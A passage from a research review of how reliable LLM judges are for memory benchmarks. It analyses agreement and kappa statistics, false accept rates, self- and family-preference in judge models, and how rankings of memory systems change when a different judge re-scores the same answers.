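| Agreement | 93.0% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.83 | About 0.84 |
| False accept rate | 17% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| False reject rate | 3% | 7% | About 12% |
| Judged accuracy compared with human grading | 3 points higher | 2.7 points lower | 7.7 points lower |

These three judges have almost the same agreement and kappa, but the first inflates scores and the third lowers them considerably. Kappa treats false accepts and false rejects as the same kind of disagreement, so it can't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower scores. The four counts do show this, and a paper can report them in one sentence.

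The counts also help estimate a judge's precision on weaker systems. *AMA-Bench* reports a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the answers the judge accepted were right. Those answers came from GPT-5.2, which the annotators found right 68% of the time. The memory systems in the main comparison use Qwen3-32B, and one of them, Mem1, has a judged accuracy of 12%. If a system were right 10% of the time and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, about four in ten accepted answers would be wrong. The error rates might also differ, since the annotators didn't grade any answers from those systems.

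### When nearly every answer passes

Raw agreement can be high simply because most answers are right. If human raters mark 95 of 100 answers correct, a script that always prints CORRECT agrees with them 95% of the time. Its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 95%.

This correction has an awkward side effect. Take a judge that gets 7% of right answers and 7% of wrong answers wrong, whatever system it grades:

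| Share of answers that are right | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 70% | 93% | 57% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 93% | 78% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 93% | 85% | 0.54 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its kappa falls as the share of right answers rises. A low kappa may therefore mean a poor judge or a sample with very few wrong answers. Comparing kappas from two papers makes little sense without knowing the share of right answers in each.

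StreamMemBench gives an example of high raw agreement with a low kappa, though for the test material and not the judge. Two annotators reviewed 210 items to decide whether the evidence, tasks and simulated feedback were sound. The feedback passed 93.3% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.39. If each annotator passed that share, they would agree by chance on 87.5% of the items, and a kappa of 0.39 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 92%. That is nearly the same raw agreement as in *REMem*, with less than half the kappa.

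The judge's own results are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues report agreement with people of 91.7% to 96.1% on the four decisions, but kappas of only 0.61 to 0.70. The published pass rates are not lopsided enough to explain the gap. For the first task, agreement of 94.4% and a kappa of 0.69 would require about nine in ten verdicts to be the same, whether passes or failures. In the main results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answerer, systems passed that task about 26% of the time on average. With that mix and the same agreement, kappa would be about 0.85.

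Perhaps the sampled tests were not typical, or the team combined the figures for the eight systems differently. We could tell from the four counts for each decision. Without those counts, the 0.69 is weak evidence that this judge is worse than the one in *AMA-Bench*.

### Evidence from 21 judges

The widest comparison of raw agreement with kappa comes from outside memory research. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models released up to March 2026 by nine providers. They used three benchmarks in which the judge compares two responses. MT-Bench records the response that human experts preferred, JudgeBench records the response that is objectively correct, and RewardBench records the response that its makers chose as better.

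On RewardBench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88. This is the kappa the formula predicts, since a coin flip would agree half the time and (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. GPT-4o mini, the judge in many LoCoMo papers, agreed 83% of the time and had a kappa of 0.62.

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement, a gap Norman and colleagues call "kappa deflation". Chance agreement, which they give as the cause, can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time. There were three possible labels (first response, second response or tie), and the paper assumes chance agreement of about a third. On that assumption, kappa should be about 0.77, but the paper reports 0.51.

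The large gap between raw agreement and kappa probably arises because they were calculated on different sets of items. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The paper also attributes the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. Its advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, but the gap doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from a memory benchmark's agreement figure.

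Judges' agreement with human raters varied far more on JudgeBench (kappa from 0.27 to 0.88) than on MT-Bench (0.38 to 0.51). Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Agreement with people on one task is evidently a poor guide to agreement on another, so a judge that does well on chatbot preferences still needs to be checked on memory answers.

Newer judges also do not always agree more with people. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had the lowest kappa of any judge on MT-Bench (0.376), slightly below GPT-4o mini from July 2024 (0.396). It did better than the older model on the other two benchmarks, by a wide margin on RewardBench. The team had switched off hidden reasoning in several newer models, including this one, which may have lowered their scores.

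Two popular memory judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, did badly on JudgeBench, with kappas of 0.33 and 0.47. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding problems and doesn't give judges a gold answer, so these figures don't contradict the 93% agreement on LoCoMo answers. But they suggest that such judges depend heavily on the gold answer and would be risky to use on questions that lack one.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be very consistent and still be poor. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it graded the same items again, with a reliability of 0.99, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29, partly because it favored responses based on their position in the prompt. Memory judges that grade one answer at a time can't have that bias, but they can still consistently accept wrong dates.

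### How much do people agree with each other?

A judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *Locomo-Plus*, the agreement score between two human annotators was 0.90, while the judge's agreement scores with them were 0.80 and 0.82. The paper calls this close alignment, though a judge that graded like a third annotator should also score near 0.90. These scores aren't directly comparable with the percentages from the other checks, because some question types in the benchmark have a "partial" label as well as correct and wrong.

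Memora shows a similar gap when both kinds of agreement are put on the same scale. Uddin and colleagues report 88.3% average agreement between the judges and people, and a kappa of 0.86 to 0.90 among the annotators. With two possible verdicts, 88.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.77, which occurs when chance agreement is about 50%. The judges therefore agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other, even though three models voted on every point.

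Memora's 88.3% agreement also applies to single points, not whole answers. The one-week version has 749 points for 150 questions, about five each. If errors were independent, the judges would match people on all five points of a question only about 54% of the time. Memora averages over the points, so the errors partly cancel out in the final score, but a verdict on any one question is less certain than a verdict on a single point.

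Human raters are sometimes wrong, as in the case of Melanie's charity race, where both annotators followed a faulty gold answer and rejected the correct day, while the judge accepted it. Li and colleagues argue from this case that disagreeing with people doesn't necessarily make a judge unreliable. They are right, but one case doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from human error. The team has published every human and judge label, along with the judge's reasons, so someone could go through the disagreements and count the human errors.

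The case also shows that two people can agree and both be wrong, which is especially likely when they can check an answer only against the reference answer. The *AMA-Bench* annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, but not the agent's history. If a reference answer was wrong, the judge and the annotators would usually make the same mistake, and the check would count it as agreement. Such a check tests whether the judge compares two texts as a person would, but annotators must also read the evidence to test whether the judge identifies correct answers.

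### Comparing a judge with other judges

*AMA-Bench* also had four other models judge the same sample and compared their verdicts with those of its main judge, Qwen3-32B:

| Other judge | Agreement with Qwen3-32B | Possible agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 85.5% to 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8% | 84.5% to 99.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | 88.8% | 81.5% to 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.7% | 77.4% to 92.0% |

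The middle column compares models only with each other, so it does not measure accuracy. The last column shows what it implies. Qwen3-32B differed from people on 7.3% of the answers and from GPT-5.4 on 7.2%. GPT-5.4 could therefore have disagreed with people on almost none of the answers, if those two sets were nearly identical, or on as many as 14.5%, if they did not overlap.

These ranges show that DeepSeek-V3.2 can't have matched the annotators better than Qwen3-32B did. It differed from Qwen3-32B so often that some of the differences must have been on answers that Qwen3-32B had graded as people did. Each of the other three judges could have matched the annotators better or worse than Qwen3-32B. The human labels for these answers already exist, so the team could replace each range with an exact figure without collecting more labels.

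Judges may also agree often because they share a weakness. If two models both overlook a missing item in a list, they will both mark the incomplete answer correct.

### Small samples and ordinary answers

Most of these checks are too small to measure the false accept rate well. In *REMem*, the judge accepted 5 of 29 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 35% for the true rate. In *AMA-Bench*, it accepted 7 of 95, which gives an interval of about 4% to 14%. Even a perfect 30 out of 30 for one of LongMemEval's question types is consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%.

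The problem grows as memory systems improve, because a judge's false accept rate can only be measured on wrong answers. A random sample of 100 answers from a system that is 90% accurate has about ten wrong ones. If the judge rejected all ten, its false accept rate could still be as high as 26%. Measuring a rate near 10% to within five points takes about 140 wrong answers, so people would have to grade about 1,400 answers from that system. Teams can reduce the grading by adding answers from weaker systems, although those may be wrong in different ways.

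Agreement depends as much on the kind of wrong answers being graded as on their number. All six checks used answers that models gave in ordinary runs, many of which are easy to grade. A reply that names the wrong restaurant, for example, is easier to reject than a vague reply on the right topic. In Penfield's test on LoCoMo, the judge accepted about 63% of the wrong answers that were deliberately vague.

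The *REMem* table can illustrate how that would affect agreement. If all 29 wrong answers had been vague and the judge had accepted 63% of them, it would have accepted 18 instead of 5. Raw agreement would have fallen from 93% to 80%, and kappa from 0.82 to about 0.42. Real answers are unlikely to be so uniformly vague, but instructions that discourage an answerer from saying it doesn't know could make more of its answers vague. A team that changes its answerer's prompt should therefore have people grade a new sample of answers, even if the judge stays the same.

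## Do judges favour answers from their own model family?

In *User as Code* (2026), which introduces a memory system, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every system in the comparison and then judged them. A judge in this position might pass borderline answers that it would fail if another model had written them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models, which could arise when GPT-4o mini judges answers by GPT-4.1 mini.

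A judge's bias toward its own answers, or its model family's, is hard to measure because those answers may be better. If model A passes 80% of its own answers and 70% of model B's, A could be biased or could have answered more questions correctly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores that models gave their own news summaries with the scores they gave other models' summaries, and linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text. But *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of comparison can make better writing look like bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight judges with human evaluators and found significant self-preference in GPT-4.

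### Preference or guesswork?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a judge choose between its own response and another model's. To account for quality, they compare the judge's choices with a "gold judgment", the combined verdict of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The judge's DBG score is the share of comparisons in which it picks its own response, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks the judge's response.

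On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to a chatbot, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own responses over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The gold judgment picked Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Its DBG score, the difference between the two rates, is −2.2 points. A comparison with the Llama model's judgments alone would suggest that Qwen favours itself, because Llama picked Qwen's responses in only 50.0% of the same pairs. The gold judgment is imperfect, however, and agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

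Chen and colleagues found much higher DBG scores for small judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the 14-billion version. They conclude that larger judges are less biased. However, a judge that picks at random can get a high score without preferring its own responses. If a weak model's response is better in 5% of comparisons but the model picks at random, it will choose its own response half the time and score 45 points.

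Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a substitution test to separate guessing from self-preference:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own response was worse than a reference model's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own response.
3. Replace that response with one from a different model that also lost to the reference, and record the probability again.
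4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge is only guessing, the difference should be about zero. The team ran the test on reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The AlpacaEval results for Qwen2.5 reverse the trend with size:

| Parameters | Average vote for its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
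| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model performed at chance, whoever had written the response. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes depended on authorship. A DBG score can fail to show this because it also covers questions on which the judge's own response was better, so a judge that overrates its bad responses and underrates its good ones can score close to zero.

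Across all the reproductions, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. That share varies too much between judges to use as a general correction. On the mathematics test MATH-500, self-preference fell by almost 99% on average, partly because several judges favoured the substitute, which made their reductions greater than 100%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell only from 54.1 to 20.0 points, though this was measured on just 20 questions. In the reproduction of the news-summary study, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries.

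The substitute response may be somewhat better or worse than the judge's own, even if both lost to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they matched responses more closely, for example by requiring both to give the same wrong answer.

### Human scores and a separate term for family

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings to account for quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged the answers. Three people also rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. A regression then splits each judge's score into parts:

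judge's score = general leniency + (slope × human score) + self term + family term + adjustment for the quality being rated

The self term applies only if the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only if another model from its family wrote it. In the paper's example, the slope is 0.8 and the self term is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.4 to the other model's.

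GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted, and the Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The self-preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1, but it could change the result of a close comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

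The regression assumes that, apart from any self-preference, judges and people favour the same kinds of answers. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, its preference for length can look like self-preference. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the estimates, but other differences in preference could remain.

### Ranking against outside judges

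Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 real questions from physicians. Eight models answered each question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the team subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

The published win rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges ranked them at about 4.7. Its bias of 2.94 places was the largest of the eight models. All eight favoured their own answers, with an average bias of 1.22 places and a minimum of 0.32, for Qwen 3.8 27B. In a second test on simulated patient consultations, the average bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation.

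Random ranking cannot explain this pattern. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would give GPT-5.6 Sol a bias of about 0.2 places and Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers were the weakest, about 2.5. But the GPT judges may have valued something in their own answers that physicians would value too. The physician review was unfinished, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers differently from how other judges rank them, but not which rankings are right.

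The result also depends on whether the judge ranks answers or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It may be a harsh scorer, since this measure does not correct for leniency. Similarly, a memory judge's yes-or-no verdicts depend partly on how strict it is.

### Family preference without self-preference

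*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference separately from self-preference by never letting a judge grade its own output. Judges from four families compared pairs of responses to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

An obvious measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family than the other families. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had almost none, but mainly because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. The team instead compared different judges' support for the same family, counting ties and reversed verdicts as half a win:

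| Family that wrote the response | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points, before rounding |

The average difference was 6.7 points. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

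In 55% of cases, these judges picked a different winner when the order of the answers changed. Such reversals pull support towards 50%, so they could explain the Yi result. They can't explain the other three results, because each of those judges gave its own family more than 50% support, and more than the other judges gave that family.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on objective criteria

In most of the studies above, judges compare responses or rate their quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to how memory benchmarks are scored. Twelve judges decided whether outputs met criteria that a program can check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test.

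The main measure compares a judge's false accept rates, meaning the share of failed answers that it passes. It divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53 includes 1.

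The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. For failed code from its relative, GPT-oss-120B, the ratio was 12. Strong models' errors can be harder to spot, so the team also grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups and fell to zero in the easiest.

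A ratio of 20 does not show how many extra errors there were. It could come from false accept rates of 10% and 0.5%, for example, and 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5's relative bonus for its own answers was about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B's was almost 11. These bonuses were measured against a majority vote of five models, not human grades.

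### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree about which families are biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama 3 judges, while Awuni and colleagues found some in Llama 3.1. Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick overrated its own code (a ratio of 1.34) but scored its own medical answers more harshly than other models' (0.71). Evidently the version and the task matter, so a result for one Llama judge doesn't necessarily apply to the whole family.

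Some studies find no such preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts both the human ratings and the average deviation of other families' judges from a judge's scores. Its estimates for three families ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable preference for a model's own text.

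Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a large effect with human grades, and Ansari and colleagues found one without them. The missing grades could explain Ansari and colleagues' result, but differences in task and model probably matter more. The evidence supports checking each setup for self-preference, but it does not provide a standard number to subtract from scores.

### Does hiding the model's name help?

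When Ansari and colleagues repeated their rankings on 200 questions with the models' names visible, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges therefore showed self-preference even when the names were hidden, and seeing the names did not increase it.

Putting false model names on answers can test whether the name itself affects a judge's verdict. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the model names on plans for defending computer networks, and the average score did not change when a plan carried the judge's own name. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias verdicts in both directions. Leaving names out is still sensible, but most of the favouritism seems to occur even when the judge sees only the text of an answer.

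### Why might a judge favor similar text?

Judges may favour answers from their own family because the wording is familiar, an explanation proposed by Wataoka and colleagues. A language model tends to give higher probabilities to text like its own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in same-family responses about twice the probability of tokens in other responses. When they added this measure to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. This correlation could arise partly because good answers are also predictable. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference on code when they compared only the outputs most familiar to each judge, with a ratio of 1.48.

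Judges may also favour outputs because they recognize them as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge may recognize its text because the wording is familiar, so recognition is not clearly a separate cause from familiarity.

To test the role of style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style. The DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting might also have made the responses more equal in quality, which would reduce the score even if style had no effect. Awuni and colleagues found no link between a judge's support and a general measure of similarity in style and meaning, but their measure could have missed habits such as using lists.

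Shared errors are another possible explanation. A model that misreads a programming problem may write faulty code and then approve it because it misreads the problem again. Other models, related or not, may make the same mistake. When every model failed a criterion, judges from five families agreed more than chance would predict on which failures to pass. This helps explain why a majority vote of the five reduced GPT-5's ratio on code only from 20 to about 4.

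### A crossed test for memory benchmarks

A memory team can test for family preference with two answerers and two judges, one of each from family A and family B. Both judges grade the same stored answers. The scores below are invented:

| | Answerer A | Answerer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 78% | 70% |
| Judge B | 74% | 71% |

If "A on B" means judge A's score for answerer B, the interaction is:

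(A on A − B on A) − (A on B − B on B) = (78 − 74) − (70 − 71) = 5 points

Judge A gives answerer A 4 points more than judge B does, but gives answerer B 1 point less. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 5 points. If a judge's general leniency adds the same number of points to both answerers, the subtraction cancels it, along with the difference in quality between the answerers. The 5 points are then judge A's preference for answerer A plus judge B's preference for answerer B.

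The 5 points can't show how much each judge contributes. Judge A puts answerer A ahead by 8 points, and judge B puts it ahead by 3. If people grade the same answers, their gap settles the question:

| Gap according to people | Judge A's preference for A | Judge B's preference for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| 6 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| 8 points | 0 points | 5 points |

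An interaction can also appear without any family preference, because leniency usually raises the two answerers' scores by different amounts. Suppose answerer A is right 80% of the time and answerer B 60%. Judge A makes no mistakes, while judge B accepts 20% of all wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Judge B then gives scores of 84% and 68%, and the interaction is (80 − 84) − (60 − 68) = 4 points. The interaction arises because answerer B produces more wrong answers for judge B to accept.

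Human labels solve this problem too, because the team can use them to calculate false accept and false reject rates for each pairing of judge and answerer. If judge B accepts 20% of wrong answers from both answerers, its false accepts show no sign of family preference. The team should also compare similar kinds of wrong answers, since one answerer may be vaguer than the other. Including more model families would also help, because a single unusual judge would then have less influence on the comparison.

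### What carries over to gold-answer scoring

There is limited direct evidence on whether judges given a reference answer favour their own model family. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and judges compared each reply with a reference answer. It counted how often a judge accepted its own answer when all or most of the other judges rejected it. This was relatively rare for Llama 3.1 8B, and preference for related models was weaker still. The paper suggests that a clear reference answer leaves less room for bias, which is plausible, but its measure misses errors that several judges share.

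Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't always remove this preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write and judge image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, even when they were also given captions written by people. The scores are standardised, so they don't show how many points the preference added. Captions also differ from most memory answers because many different captions can suit the same picture.

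The ranking of memory systems in *User as Code* stayed the same when a Claude judge regraded the answers, which makes the ranking more credible. But one model wrote all the answers, so the comparison can't separate a judge's preference for its own family from general leniency.

The following is inference. A gold answer such as "7 May 2023" should prevent most errors that the judge shares with the answering model, because the judge doesn't have to work out the date itself. A three-word reply also contains little familiar wording for the judge to favour. Preference could affect the score more when the judge has to decide whether a vague reply is close enough, a partial list passes, or advice about camera accessories fits a rubric.

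If a quarter of the answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 15% of its own wrong answers but only 10% of another model's, self-preference adds 1.25 points to the score (0.25 × 5). The effect will probably be smaller if it occurs only on LongMemEval's preference questions, which make up about 6% of the benchmark. Even if half of those answers were wrong and the judge accepted its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than another model's, the overall score would rise by only 0.6 points.

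Any bonus a judge gives its own model family matters most when a benchmark compares different answerers, because the judge may be related to only one of them. When every memory system uses the same answerer, they all benefit. The weaker systems gain slightly more because they give more wrong answers for the judge to accept, but that would not by itself reverse the ranking.

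## Do memory results hold when the judge is replaced?

Researchers can test whether a ranking of memory systems depends on the judge by re-judging, which means having a different judge score the same stored answers. In the tests so far, large leads have mostly survived, but smaller ones have shrunk, grown or reversed, even when one model wrote all the answers. Using the same answerer and judge for every system therefore does not guarantee that the judge's errors affect them all equally.

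### When a fixed judge's errors cancel

Suppose a system answers a share t of the questions correctly, and the judge has a false reject rate r and a false accept rate a. Then:

judged accuracy = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

If two systems have true accuracies t₁ and t₂ and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both, subtracting one score from the other gives:

judged gap = (t₁ − t₂) × (1 − r − a)

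The judge's errors shrink the gap between two systems, as in the earlier example where 20 points became 15, but the better system stays ahead as long as r and a add up to less than 100%. A new judge has its own r and a, but it also multiplies every gap by a single number. Replacing the judge should therefore not change the ranking, apart from chance.

The argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts 10% of system A's wrong answers and 40% of system B's. If A is right 80% of the time and B 75%, A scores 82% and B scores 85%.

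Such differences are more likely when the systems use different answerers, because one answerer may be vaguer or related to the judge. They aren't inevitable, since LongMemEval's judge did almost equally well on answers by GPT-4o and by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Even when the same model answers for every memory system, its answers can differ depending on what it reads. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer for every system. With records retrieved by similarity, 98 of its 263 wrong answers about long histories said the information was missing. With a more elaborate layered memory, only 8 of its 132 wrong answers did, and the rest gave a specific wrong answer. A judge can easily reject "I have no record of that", but it may accept a wrong answer that is close to the correct one.

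### One set of answers, two judges

In Spencer's benchmark, a program draws up a timeline of facts for each fictional user, and a language model then writes chats and emails that contain those facts. The gold answers come from the timeline, so nobody has to extract them from the finished text. Fourteen users have short histories, with 275 questions in all. Six more have nine-week histories, with 108 questions at each of weeks 3, 6 and 9. Haiku answered every question three times.

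The main comparison has four memory systems and a baseline:

- The curated map is a text summary with a size limit, so old material drops out as the history grows.
- Vector search retrieves the stored records most similar to the question.
- The graph stores facts as links between people and things and keeps track of who said what.
- The layered system combines the graph with a summary written from it.
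- The full-history baseline has Haiku read everything.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers first. DeepSeek V3.2 then re-judged all 8,985 of them, including those that Sonnet had rejected.

| System | Short histories, Sonnet | Short histories, DeepSeek | Long histories, Sonnet | Long histories, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 94.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 67.2% |
| Vector search | 91.0% | 78.8% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
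| Graph | 93.2% | 81.2% | 81.8% | 70.6% |
| Layered | 96.8% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 72.4% |
| Full history | 97.9% | 93.0% | 85.7% | 79.7% |

Sonnet and DeepSeek agreed on 87.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.60. DeepSeek rejected 1,029 answers that Sonnet had accepted and accepted only 54 that Sonnet had rejected.

DeepSeek scores the four memory systems 11 to 14 points lower than Sonnet does, but full history only 5 or 6 points lower, which is inconsistent with the cancellation argument. On short histories, replacing Sonnet with DeepSeek as judge increased full history's lead over the layered system from 9 answers to 70, out of 825, but reduced the layered system's lead over the map from 22 answers to 19, and no single multiplier can produce both changes.

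**With both judges, the graph overtook the map as histories grew longer.** With Sonnet as the judge, the map led by 5.3 points at week 3 and the graph led by 12.0 points at week 9, a swing of 17.3 points. With DeepSeek, the swing was 24.1 points.

The statistical evidence also became stronger, though less than the p-values might suggest. Spencer calculated the graph's gain separately for each of the six users. If history length made no difference, each gain would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all six would have the same sign in only 2 of the 64 possible patterns. The lowest p-value this test can produce with six users is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. DeepSeek's verdicts give this minimum, while Sonnet's give 0.063. The difference comes from one user, whose gain is exactly zero under Sonnet's verdicts and 13 points under DeepSeek's.

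This result was likely to hold with a different judge. If a judge gives the graph's answers a few extra points at both week 3 and week 9, those points cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. The result also has a clear cause, the loss of facts, which a judge can do little to hide. On questions about the oldest events, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2% as it discarded old material, while the answerer with the full history got 160 of 162 right.

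**The layered system's lead over the map was no longer statistically significant when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet as the judge.** On short histories, p rose from 0.010 to 0.15, although the lead fell only from 22 answers to 19. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Under Sonnet, the layered system won 45 of these and lost 23. Under DeepSeek, it won 88 and lost 69. DeepSeek's verdicts still favor the layered system, but a lead of about 20 is more easily explained by chance among 157 disagreements than among 68.

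**Replacing Sonnet with DeepSeek as the judge reversed which approach scored higher.** At week 9, Sonnet accepted 302 of the layered system's 324 answers and 288 of the 324 based on the full history. DeepSeek accepted 260 and 272, so the layered system went from leading by 4.3 percentage points to trailing by 3.7. The evidence for either lead is weak, with p = 0.039 under Sonnet (0.063 when calculated by user) and p = 0.18 under DeepSeek. Spencer concludes that neither approach is more accurate under both judges at nine weeks, though the layered system reads about half as much text per question.

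Spencer lists several limits. All the answers came from one model, and the long histories cover only six synthetic users, some of whom share the same sequence of facts about work. The layered system, which Spencer has released as software, was designed after an earlier version did badly on the same short histories, so its score on them is partly a score on development data. The long histories are a fairer test because Spencer generated those users after settling the design.

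No systematic human grading has yet shown which judge was right. In an informal check of about 200 verdicts, Spencer found three errors. If Sonnet erred at that rate throughout, it made about 135 errors, and DeepSeek was wrong on most of the 1,029 disputed answers. But the check was probably too small to settle the matter, especially as a person who grades generously would miss the same faults as a generous judge.

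### Strictness or family preference?

Haiku and Sonnet are both Claude models, so Sonnet may have favoured Haiku's answers. Over the whole set, it accepted 87% of them and DeepSeek accepted 77%. Family preference could account for some of that gap, but so could ordinary differences in strictness:

| Explanation | On Haiku's answers | On answers from a DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek is stricter with everyone | Sonnet accepts more | Sonnet accepts more, by a similar margin |
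| Each judge favours its own family | Sonnet accepts more | The gap shrinks or reverses |

Spencer's data cover only the first column of predictions, where the two explanations predict the same result. A third judge would not be enough to separate them. If a Google model's grades agreed with DeepSeek's, for instance, Sonnet could still be lenient toward all answers or toward Claude's in particular. The crossed test for family preference needs answers from a second model, and human grades would also help.

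The full-history results rule out the simplest form of family preference, a fixed bonus for anything a Claude model writes. Over both sets of histories, Sonnet accepted almost the same number of answers from the layered system (1,639) as from full history (1,641). DeepSeek then rejected 247 of those layered-system answers but only 122 of the full-history ones. Haiku wrote both groups, so something else must differ between them. Perhaps answers based on a summary more often lack a detail or get it slightly wrong, and Sonnet accepts such answers while DeepSeek doesn't. If so, DeepSeek's ranking would be closer to the truth under a strict standard. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek rejects sound answers because of their wording.

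In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (Liu, 2026), however, DeepSeek V3.2 was the most lenient of four judges and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest. These judges gave scores from 1 to 5 instead of marking answers right or wrong, and Sonnet was not among them. Still, strictness evidently depends on the task and the other judges in the comparison, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

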